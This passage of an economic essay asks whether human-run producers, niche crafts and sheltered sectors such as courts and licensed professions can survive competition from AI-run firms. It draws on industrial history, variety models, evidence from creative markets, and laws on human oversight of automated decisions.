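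Policy helps to protect the premium. Swiss law restricts the "Swiss made" label to watches with enough Swiss content, and the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry pursues counterfeiters across Asia. But the label certifies where a watch is made and doesn't require that people make the decisions, so an AI-run company could buy a Swiss watch factory, keep its watchmakers and go on using the label.

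Luxury demand is also narrow. The Federation describes a ten-year decline in entry-level watches, and exports to China fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025. Total exports fell another 3.1% in the first five months of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

### Small firms that work together

Other small producers survived by sharing costs and by making goods that changed too often for mass production. In *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984), Michael Piore and Charles Sabel called this flexible specialisation, in which skilled workers use general-purpose machines to make a changing range of products. They argued that mass production had won partly through political choices, not because it was always more efficient. Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin made the historical case a year later, with examples such as the silk weavers of Lyon and the cutlers of Solingen and Sheffield.

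Such firms often cluster in an industrial district, a town or region where many small businesses specialise in stages of the same trade. They can share a training school, a trademark or an expensive machine, and agree on minimum pay so that they compete on design rather than wages. Piore and Sabel's best-known example was Prato, a wool town near Florence, where merchants divided orders among hundreds of workshops. Piore and Sabel reported that textile employment there stayed at about 45,000 from 1966 to 1976 while it fell in Britain, France and Germany.

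In the 1850s, silk-ribbon weavers in Coventry put power looms in their cottages and ran them from a shared steam engine, so families could use the machines without moving into a factory. Allen notes that this cost more than factory production. A tariff also protected the trade, which collapsed after Britain dropped its duties on French silk in 1860.

Philip Scranton's *Endless Novelty* (1997) describes similar production in the United States, where firms made locomotives, machine tools, furniture and jewellery to order or in small batches between 1865 and 1925. Some were very large. The Baldwin Locomotive Works employed over 17,000 people in 1907, when each railway wanted its own designs. It built its last locomotive in 1956, after General Motors had persuaded the railways to buy standardised diesels. Baldwin's niche had depended on railways wanting variety, which they gave up once a standard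 product was good enough.

Karel Williams and colleagues argued in 1987 that Piore and Sabel's division between mass production and flexible specialisation did not fit real factories, many of which made varied products in large volumes. In *Lean and Mean* (1994), Bennett Harrison argued that large companies were taking over or coming to dominate the successful districts. Prato's textile industry has since lost more than half its jobs. Still, successful districts were common in Italy, where the national statistics office counted 156 industrial districts in 2001, with about 39% of the country's manufacturing jobs. The criticism that their success was temporary has held up better than the criticism that it was rare.

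### The crafts that disappeared

All these examples may reflect survivorship bias, because a craft that survived or came back attracts more attention than one that vanished. Raffaelli mentions fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records as other old technologies that found new buyers, and craft beer is a similar case. Such examples show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to list the trades that existed in 1780 and trace what happened to each.

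Mechanization put large numbers of hand textile workers out of work. Allen estimates that by 1770 most women in England were employed spinning wool at home on wheels. Machine-made yarn became so cheap that they stopped, and their families lost the income. Makers of pillow lace, who wove it by hand from threads on bobbins, lasted into the twentieth century before machines ended their trade too. By 1860 only 10,000 cotton handloom weavers remained, 4% of the number in 1820, and they made almost none of the cloth.

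Surviving craft producers look more important when measured by revenue than by units made. Switzerland led the world in watch exports by value in 2008, but its mechanical watches were about one in 280 of the watches made that year. If human-run producers survived in the same way, their revenue could look healthy even though almost everything people used came from AI-run firms.

### Whether the same protections would work against AI

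Displaced weavers lost control of their work to mill owners, who were also people. The weavers could eventually bargain with these owners, go into business themselves or find other jobs, but adjustment was slow. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an 1840 report that one weaving district still had a third more weavers than the trade needed, even after relief and outdoor work had reduced their number. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) describes conditions in Manchester in the 1830s as appalling and says prosperity became widely shared after about 1850. The economist David Ricardo had warned in 1821 that nobody would demand labour if machines could do all the work that labour does.

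If AI took over most other jobs too, people with no better option would work for very little, as they did in Ulster, and falling wages might delay exit for longer than they did in cotton. Suppose the reviewing firm's reviewers accepted half their pay, cutting the cost of review from $1 a claim to 50 cents. With other costs at $10, the cost gap would fall from 1.1 to 1.05. If those other costs fell to 10 cents, the gap would be 6 even at half pay. Reviewers can't work for less than they need to live on, while the cost of running an AI system has no such floor. Human-run producers might last for decades by paying low wages, but the people in them could be close to absolute disempowerment.

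High pay can also endanger workers by making it worthwhile to replace them. Hand weavers' earnings from 1793 to 1817 were nearly double what they would have been without the boom in yarn, and Allen argues that this made the power loom worth developing. The first commercially successful loom averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete partly because its owners ran it for longer hours and paid women less to operate it, but also because hand-woven cloth was so expensive. Without the boom, the loom would have had to run about twice as fast to break even. AI could similarly produce so many decisions that human reviewers became scarce and well paid, which would make even a mediocre automatic reviewer worth buying.

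Specializing in goods that machines can't yet make would probably protect people for less time than it protected handloom weavers. Inventors had to adapt the power loom to one kind of cloth after another, whereas an improvement in a general-purpose AI system may affect many trades at once.

Luxury demand requires some rich buyers, but it doesn't require most people's incomes to rise. If the owners of AI-run firms grew wealthy while wages fell, they might buy more handmade goods than anyone does now. But they could support only a limited number of producers, who would depend on this small group's tastes. Like the wedding photographer's couples, these buyers would also have to care who made the decisions.

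Cooperation helps small firms compete with large ones, but it helps human-run firms less when their competitors are run by AI. Twenty human-run firms that review claims could share a school for reviewers that none could afford alone, but each would still pay $1 more per claim than its AI-run rival. AI-run firms could also share training and designs, at a lower cost.

Policy can protect a producer however much cheaper its competitors are, but only while the government keeps that policy. Coventry's weavers lost their tariff while Britain still needed its workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needed its workers would have even less reason to protect them.

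## Whether cheap AI customization fills the niches

Many small producers survive because their market is too small for a large firm to serve profitably. Suppose 2,000 beekeepers would each pay $50 a year for accounting software that understands honey sales and hive records, for a total of at most $100,000 a year. A software company that had to spend $300,000 a year adapting its product to beekeeping would stay away, while a beekeeper who programs in the evenings could live on that income. The company's fixed cost protects her. If AI cut that cost to $3,000 a year, the company would break even with 60 of her 2,000 customers.

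### How many varieties a market can hold

Salop's *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (1979) is the usual source for a model that bends Hotelling's line into a circle, so that any number of firms can space themselves evenly. The circle is one unit round, and travelling costs buyers t per unit of distance. With n identical firms, each charges t/n above its unit cost and serves 1/n of the buyers, so it earns t/n² per buyer in the market. New firms enter until this only just covers the fixed cost F, also counted per buyer, which gives

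n = √(t/F)

A hundredfold fall in F therefore produces only ten times as many varieties, because each newcomer lowers prices as well as taking customers. The textbook chapter *The Circle Model* derives the same formula and shows that half as many firms would minimise the total cost of travel and entry. That result depends on firms competing only with their neighbours. Chen and Riordan note that a market where every firm competes with every other can also end up with too few varieties.

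To apply this to claims, let positions on the circle stand for kinds of claim, from fishing boats to racehorses. Suppose t is $10 and the market has a million claims. If adapting a service to one kind of claim costs $400,000, the market has room for five firms, each charging $2 above its unit cost. If AI cuts the cost of adapting to $4,000, the market has room for fifty firms, each charging 20 cents above its unit cost.

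Suppose the reviewing firm, which spends an extra $1 per claim and has already paid its setup costs, takes one position, and AI-run firms that keep to those prices take the others. With five firms in the market, the reviewing firm's best price leaves it with 15% of the claims. With fifty, it sells nothing, because even the insurer whose claims suit it best would pay only 20 cents more than the nearest rival's price. That is 40 cents above the rival's cost per claim, while the reviewing firm's cost is $1 above it. In Hotelling's model, a constant extra cost of $1 did not change the firm's share, but the number of rivals there was fixed.

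### A hundred AI-made varieties against one

In a market like music, almost any product can draw customers from any other. The formula for shares can be extended to one human-run variety that faces n AI-made ones, where g is the cost gap and r again measures how sharply buyers respond to it:

g^(−r) / (g^(−r) + n)

With g at 1.1 and r at 2, the human-run variety has 45% of the market against one AI-made variety, 7.6% against ten and 0.8% against a hundred. The cost gap contributes very little to this decline, since without it the share would still fall from 50% to 1%.

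But the formula treats every new variety as equally different from all the others, whereas a hundred thrillers generated from similar prompts would mostly take readers from one another. Economists account for this with nested models, which group similar products together. If s measures how alike the AI-made varieties are, n of them attract only as many buyers as n^(1−s) completely distinct ones would. The table shows the human-run share with the same g and r.

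| AI-made varieties | No more alike than any two products (s = 0) | Partly alike (s = 0.5) | Interchangeable (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 21% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 7.6% | 45% |

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI outputs resemble each other. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with the option of first getting one or more ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with, but also more similar to each other. However, the writers all used one model through the same interface, whereas a publisher that wanted to fill a whole market would ask for variety and could check the output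 for it.

The volume of AI output may also make good work harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats this volume as a kind of pollution and proposes taxing it. In its simulation, producers who compete on technical skill disappear, while those who turn to nuance and intent survive. This result is hopeful for people, but it depends on what the simulated AI does badly, and real AI systems may not stay bad at those things.

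### The same tools in human hands

A human-run firm can also use AI to multiply its own varieties. Ten human-run varieties competing with ten AI-made ones together hold 45% of the market, the same share as one competing with one. The beekeeper could release versions of her software for orchards and goat farms that she would never have had time to program by hand.

The time she needs to make decisions limits how many versions she can add. If it takes her a week to work out what a group like goat farmers needs, she can add about fifty versions a year, while an AI-run company might add fifty in a morning. She could keep up by letting the AI decide what goes into each version, but then she would no longer really be running the business.

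Someone selling to a niche, such as goat farmers, also needs those customers to find her. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Long Tail* (2006) that online shops with unlimited shelf space and good search tools would shift sales from hits to a "long tail" of many obscure products. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School disputed this in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). She found that on the music service Rhapsody, which offered more than a million tracks, the top 10% of tracks got 78% of plays and the top 1% got 32%. Anderson replied that 1% of a million tracks is still 10,000 tracks, and that using percentages of a growing catalogue makes the tail look weaker than it is.

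Anderson is right that platforms can profit from a million tracks that each earn a dollar, but a musician has to live on what her own tracks earn. In Elberse's data, the average track outside the top 10% got about a thirtieth as many plays as the average track inside it. AI-made work mostly makes the tail longer. Better search tools could help a buyer find the one person who makes exactly what he wants, but the assistant doing the searching may also be able to make it on the spot.

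### AI-made images

Most sellers of AI-made work so far seem to be people who decide what to make and sell. Evidence from creative markets therefore shows how AI-made products compete with human-made ones, but is less informative about AI-run producers.

The most careful study, Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), examines a stock-image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-made images. Sellers had to label these images, and the platform kept them out of editorial and branded content for legal reasons. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare searches for terms like "tennis ball" with searches for brands like Starbucks, which the new policy did not affect. They followed 1,841 search terms and 3.3 million images. The platform does not price images differently, so AI-made ones could not win buyers by being cheaper.

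The latest estimates from this research, in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026), are that the new policy raised the number of images produced by 136% and total sales by 82%. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists making them fell by 29%. AI-made images therefore took some existing sales and also created new ones.

It is less clear whether small markets protected artists. Goldberg and Lam's estimates don't support the claim in their introduction that production in niche markets tipped almost completely to AI. In small markets, meaning search terms with fewer images than the median of 374, output of human-made images fell by about 13% and sales by about 23%, compared with about 25% and 38% in larger markets. AI-made images did enter small markets faster, and total output there rose by more than 160%, but much of that output seems to have met previously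 unserved demand. However, the chance that a new human-made image would sell fell by 7 percentage points in small markets and by only 4 in large ones.

According to Goldberg, AI-made images were also heavily concentrated in certain kinds of picture, and artists who worked without AI responded by moving into niches. Fewer of these artists shared the remaining market. Goldberg and Lam estimate that concentration among sellers of human-made images rose about as much as if a typical market had gone from seven equal sellers to five, while concentration among all sellers barely changed.

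Illustrators on Pixiv, a platform for anime-style and manga-style art, reacted similarly. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators posted significantly less and lost viewers' attention. Those who drew characters from franchises where AI users posted heavily cut back the most. The more exposed illustrators also avoided tags popular with AI users and drew from a wider range of franchises. Comic artists suffered less because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next, which is difficult for image generators to produce. They would lose that protection if generators overcame this difficulty.

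### AI-made music and novels

Supply and consumption differ most in music. Deezer, a French streaming service, received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. By October the number was nearly 90,000 a day, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, typically meant to collect royalties without real listeners. If 85% is right and still holds, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks is below half a percent of all streams.

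That figure may reflect Deezer's policy more than its listeners' taste, because the service keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Among more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one such track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, but most streaming users believe their playlists contain none.

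Listeners may care least about who made a piece of music when it plays in the background. Anadolu's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?* cites a 2024 projection by CISAC, a confederation of authors' and composers' societies, that by 2028 AI would account for around 20% of streaming revenue but about 60% of revenue from music libraries, which license tracks for uses such as films and advertisements.

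In the sample of self-published genre fiction that Chakrabarty, Liu, Ginsburg and Dhillon studied, the share of sales going to books with more than 25% AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. These books made up 20% of the titles in the sample, 12% of sales around launch, and 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles.

In seven of eight genres, 2025 books with no AI text earned less per title than 2023 books with no AI text. The exception was the combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror genre, where revenue per title rose 35% and AI text had arrived last and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI-made books diluting the market, though readers' tastes could also have shifted towards fantasy for other reasons.

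NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that books containing AI text made up more than half of releases in 2025, and that readers used them less than other books. They calculated that readers gained only modestly from the extra choice. Authors who had published before the AI boom released more books than they used to, while their output of books without AI text stayed stable. Lower earnings may come well before people leave the trade, as with the handloom weavers.

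### Clients who no longer hire anyone

Freelancers can lose work to clients who now do it themselves, rather than to competitors. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied job posts on a large freelancing platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Within eight months, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17%.

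These results reflect the weak models of 2022 and 2023. They also include a kind of loss that the formula for shares leaves out. When a shop owner designs her own leaflet with AI, the designer she used to hire loses a customer, but the shop owner has not switched from a human-run producer to an AI-run one. She now makes the decisions herself, which may give her more control than she had before.

### Paying for human origin

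AI-made varieties can crowd a niche based on taste, but however many there are, they cannot enter one where buyers pay for a person's involvement. The size of such a niche depends on how much extra buyers will pay for that involvement. The reviewing firm needs insurers to pay about 10% more, while a novelist whose rivals can produce a book for almost nothing may need readers to cover her whole income.

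People say they care whether art is made by AI. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 80% wanted labels on AI music and 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out tracks made entirely by AI. *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 participants. People valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not tell it from human-made art.

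The people who gave these answers did not have to back them with money or time, but participants in an experiment by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College did. Abel and Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the fiction writer Jason Brown and gave the first half to more than 650 people, telling some that Brown had written it and others that AI had. Those told that AI had written it rated it lower. Both groups still gave up about the same amount of money and time to read the ending, even though almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

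The experiment suggests that a survey can overstate the premium that human-run producers would actually receive. But a single story is weak evidence, and someone halfway through a plot may want to know how it ends no matter who wrote it. The same readers might have refused to buy the story in the first place.

Stock images provide a larger test with real buyers. Buyers can see which images are AI-made and filter them out, and AI-made and human-made images are priced the same, but buyers still bought AI-made images in large numbers. Demand for human-made work is probably at its weakest in this market, because someone who needs a picture of a petrol pump for an article has little reason to care whether a person made it.

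Streaming subscribers pay the same whatever they play, so they can hardly pay a premium for human musicians. Their preference can only affect which tracks they choose. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that listeners replay AI-generated songs they like as they would any others but feel "much less attachment to AI artists" (Reuters, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). If he is right, human musicians may keep their advantage in selling concert tickets long after they have lost it in background listening. Deezer planned to let users filter AI-generated songs out of search results starting in December 2026. The number who do so will measure the preference better than a survey, but it won't measure how much they would pay for human music.

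### Proving who made it

Buyers can't pay extra for human origin unless they can recognise it. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, tossing a coin for each song would succeed 12.5% of the time, compared with the 3% of people who passed.

Software can do much better, at least with current music generators. Deezer claims its detection tool is 99.8% accurate, according to Clubic's *Musique générée par IA*. The tool misses about two AI-generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. With 90,000 AI-generated tracks arriving each day, about 180 would get through. These are the company's own figures for a product it licenses to others, and they cover only music made entirely by AI. Lanternier told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance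 remain harder to detect.

Another approach is to have producers vouch for their own work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark in 2025 that relies largely on authors' word. Anadolu reports that Bandcamp, an online music shop, has banned music made wholly or substantially by AI, and that the radio company iHeart promises not to play synthetic singers presented as human. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, credible provenance and enforceable signals become economically important. Enforcement matters because a premium for human-made work also rewards cheating. If readers paid $5 more for a novel with the mark, anyone who could fake the mark would earn that $5 too.

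Verifying that a person made the decisions is even harder. The reviewing firm could employ fifty reviewers who approve everything, and its invoices would look the same. Someone who buys a single novel has no way to test for this, but an insurer could add a hundred files with known errors to a month's claims and count how many the reviewers correct. The count would show whether the insurer was getting anything for the extra dollar it pays per claim.

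## Sheltered and non-market sectors

A sheltered sector, such as the courts, is one whose survival does not depend on beating rivals on cost. Someone who appeals against a tax bill can't take the appeal to a cheaper court, and courts keep their budgets even if someone else could do the work for less. The no-shelter premise is that nothing escapes the competition, so large sheltered sectors count against it. However, an organisation that faces no rivals can still hand its decisions to AI.

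### Kinds of shelter and their size

The table gives rounded US figures from the country's statistical agencies for various years in the past decade or so.

| Sector | What keeps it going | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration, courts and state schools | Taxes | 23 million jobs, about 15% of the total |
| Licensed professions | Laws that keep out people without a licence | About a fifth of people in work hold a licence |
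| Non-profit bodies | Donations, grants and fees | 13 million jobs, not counting many churches |
| Households and volunteers | Unpaid time | Housework and care would add about a quarter to GDP; over a quarter of people volunteer for an organisation |
| Local services | Distance from rivals | 14 million jobs in hotels and restaurants, 8 million in construction |

The sectors overlap. A nurse in a public hospital has both a government job and a licence, so adding up the rows would count her twice. In Britain the public sector employs about 6 million people, a little under a fifth of everyone in work.

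Some of these shelters are much weaker than others. A restaurant is safe from rivals in another country, but not from an AI-run restaurant across the road, so most local services don't really meet the definition. Licensing protects a dentist from unlicensed competitors, but not from other dentists, who may let software decide which teeth to fill. A charity that runs care homes for a city may have to bid against companies for the contract. Households don't close when somebody else can do their work more cheaply, but they can stop doing that work themselves, as most families stopped making their own clothes.

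Government and non-profit organisations together provide a little under a quarter of American payroll jobs. Even if some non-profits compete for contracts, that is too much of the economy for the no-shelter premise to be literally true today. Its defenders need to show that pressure reaches these organisations in some other way.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described one such pressure in the 1960s, when they studied why orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. Musicians needed as many hours as ever to perform a symphony, but their pay had to keep up with pay in industries where each worker produced more every year. This effect became known as Baumol's cost disease.

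Suppose a clerk at an insurance company settles 20 claims a day, and an officer at a public tribunal hears 2 appeals. Both earn $200 a day, so a claim costs $10 in labour and a hearing costs $100. Better software then lets the clerk settle 40 claims a day, and competition between employers doubles her pay to $400. A claim still costs $10. The tribunal must also pay $400 or lose its officers, but they still hear only 2 appeals a day. A hearing now costs $200, which is as much as 20 claims, up from 10.

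People can still afford the hearings. If 10 of every 100 workers are hearing officers and everyone earns the same, the tribunal takes 10% of all pay both before and after the change, so the same tax rate pays for the same number of hearings. But if appeals increase in line with claims, the tribunal would need about 18 of the 100 workers and the same share of all pay. The remaining 82 clerks would settle over 80% more claims than 90 did before, so people would have more of both services. However, the finance ministry would face a much larger bill for hearings and would look for savings, even though the tribunal had no rival.

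AI could change this in two ways. First, if it replaces the clerks instead of making them more productive, pay may not rise. A hearing would still cost $100, but the government would lose the taxes that the clerks used to pay. Second, if AI could decide an appeal for $1, the ministry could cut the cost of each hearing by 99%. An orchestra could not save money this way and still have musicians, but the tribunal could keep its name and budget line after its officers had stopped deciding anything.

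Governments already count on similar savings. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. Most of that would presumably come from stopping wrongful payments rather than from employing fewer people, but a finance ministry values both kinds of saving.

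### Laws that require a human decision

Laws can also create a shelter inside a competitive market. If a law required effective human review of every insurance claim, both claims firms would spend $11 per claim and the cost gap would disappear. If the law required only a human signature, and each signature cost 5 cents, the AI-run firm would spend $10.05 per claim and its competitor would still spend about 1.09 times as much. The protection depends on whether a signature alone satisfies the law.

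The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

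A clerk with no power to refuse would not meet this standard, but a trained official who could overrule the system and never does might, because these provisions mostly concern what overseers can do. Verfassungsblog (2025) makes the related criticism that overseers can easily become rubber stampers, particularly when a system is complex. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

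None of this applies yet. The duty was to take effect for most of these uses on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the date for AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This may be a good reason, but the delay shows that legislators will postpone a shelter when it is more burdensome than they had planned.

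British law deals more directly with the person who merely signs off on a decision. The Data Protection Act's section on law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's draft guidance says that rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement. The person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge it.

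However, Britain has also made it easier to do without such a person. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the new rules as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation whose reviewers only sign off on automated decisions may therefore be able to carry on lawfully, as long as the people affected can contest them.

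California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers dismissals and discipline from July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers, including public ones, may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result. Employers may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

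Signing off without any check would therefore break the law, but a fairly shallow check might not. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. Suppose the data show that a driver missed twelve deliveries but not that her van had broken down. The reviewer could confirm the missed deliveries and approve her dismissal without talking to her.

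Enforcement may also be weak. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and its record of the bill's earlier versions shows that legislators removed a right for workers to sue for damages. If a careful review took five hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it would cost $300. An employer that skipped the reviews and expected to be penalized for one dismissal in ten would expect to pay an average of $50 per dismissal in penalties, though courts can order other remedies. Unions can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement.

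The law covers much less than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have applied to hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and would have covered independent contractors. The law he signed does not require a reviewer when AI makes those decisions.

Licensing rules protect the judgement of particular professions. Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement (PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*). The state also prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. The word "fully" could matter a great deal, because a lawyer who changes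 two sentences in an AI-written brief has not fully handed it over but may have decided very little. The hospital rule is similarly difficult to enforce, because a doctor who agrees with the software after thought leaves the same record as one who agrees without thinking.

### Work that people may want to keep human

People might keep hiring humans for some jobs even if no law requires it. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call a job nostalgic if people hire a human for it only because they want a human, although a machine could do the work better and more cheaply. They give priests, judges and lawmakers as possible examples. They argue that such jobs will last only if people can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when the machines have an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay for them.

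Korinek and Juelfs doubt that the preference would survive a large difference in quality. Well-designed artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, and insisting on worse judgments could seem "brutish". This argument is persuasive for driving, where hardly anyone would accept more deaths to keep human drivers, but less so for courts. *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes a taste for work done by people from "moral limits", which apply where people believe that a decision requires a human being's moral judgement. A defendant could accept that a machine makes fewer mistakes and still think that only a person should be able to send someone to prison.

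Income is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the 1,000 adults in a town have a combined income of $50 million a year and spend a fifth of it on services they want from people. That supports 200 jobs at $50,000 each. If their total income falls to $10 million, the same fifth supports only 40. If all 200 workers stay and share the money, they get $10,000 each, which may be less than they need to live on. Korinek and Juelfs call this weak economic redundancy: some work still needs people, but demand for it is so low that the market wage falls below subsistence.

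People without wages could pay for human services out of benefits or income from shares in AI-run firms. Korinek and Juelfs point out that an economy able to replace all labour would produce so much that sharing it should in principle be easy. But they also argue that firms would not have to keep consumers solvent, since machines could produce goods for other machines. The owners of AI-run firms would therefore have no commercial need to support the town's incomes.

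Sheltered sectors thus depend on decisions made outside them. Judges don't fund their own courts, and a church can't pay a priest if its members have nothing to give. Korinek and Juelfs expect governments to tax land and whatever else gains from technology as wages decline, and the revenue could pay for many judges. But the corporate lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues expect could defeat such taxes, and the courts would then lose funding even if as many people used them as before. A government worried about rival states might also divert the money to defence.

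### How fast sheltered bodies delegate

British figures suggest that public bodies may delegate decisions sooner than most firms. The Information Commissioner's Office reports that only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024, while public bodies use it "extensively". By November 2025, a public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools, including some that score benefit claims for risk and choose which taxpayers to investigate.

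This is a poor comparison, however. The ICO gives no percentage for public bodies, and the register includes tools that influence a decision without making it, while the 1% covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many firms also avoid that label by calling their systems decision support. Looser definitions give much higher figures for firms. In an OECD survey described in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management.

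Size may explain part of the difference, since a tax office handles millions of similar cases and a plumbing firm doesn't. Large financial companies are a better comparison for government departments. According to the ICO, three quarters of British financial firms used AI in 2024, and 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These firms compete hard but have still kept people involved in nearly all their uses of AI, perhaps because regulators hold them responsible for mistakes.

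How much those people do is uncertain. In another survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 2% reported no oversight. But A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. Self-reports therefore probably overstate human control, in sheltered bodies as well as firms.

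The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples from public services in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, in northern England, began using an algorithm in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say over whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the algorithm. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Durham faced no pressure from rival police forces, so competition can't explain why officers followed the algorithm. Convenience and trust in the machine are more likely reasons.

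The evidence on how professionals respond to AI is better than the evidence on how much they delegate to it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, regardless of experience. A law that allows only licensed doctors to make the diagnosis would not have prevented those errors. The EDPS recommends showing doctors how confident the system is and training them in its weaknesses. In a later checklist (EDPS, 2026), it says that riskier uses need more formal and robust oversight.

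A sheltered body may even find it easier to delegate than a firm does, because the people it serves can't leave. An insurer can drop a claims firm whose machine makes too many mistakes, but a benefit claimant can't switch to another welfare office. In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. They couldn't switch to another regulator, but they protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

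## Surviving in a niche and keeping influence

In 2020 the British government restored students' grades even though it hardly depended on their work, presumably because it feared angry voters. Cases like this bear on the influence premise, that people lose influence once human-run producers are gone or marginal. Even if the premise is right, it doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence as long as those producers survive.

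### A growing sector with a shrinking share

Suppose human-run and AI-run producers each start with half of an economy. Human-run output then grows 2% a year and AI-run output grows 20%.

| Year | Human-run output | AI-run output | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 6.19 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 38.3 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 1.81 | 237 | 0.8% |

If AI-run output grows 20% a year, then after thirty years the human-run sector is 81% larger than at the start but makes up less than 1% of the economy. No large economy has ever grown that fast for that long. If AI-run output grew 5% a year instead, the human-run share would still be 30%.

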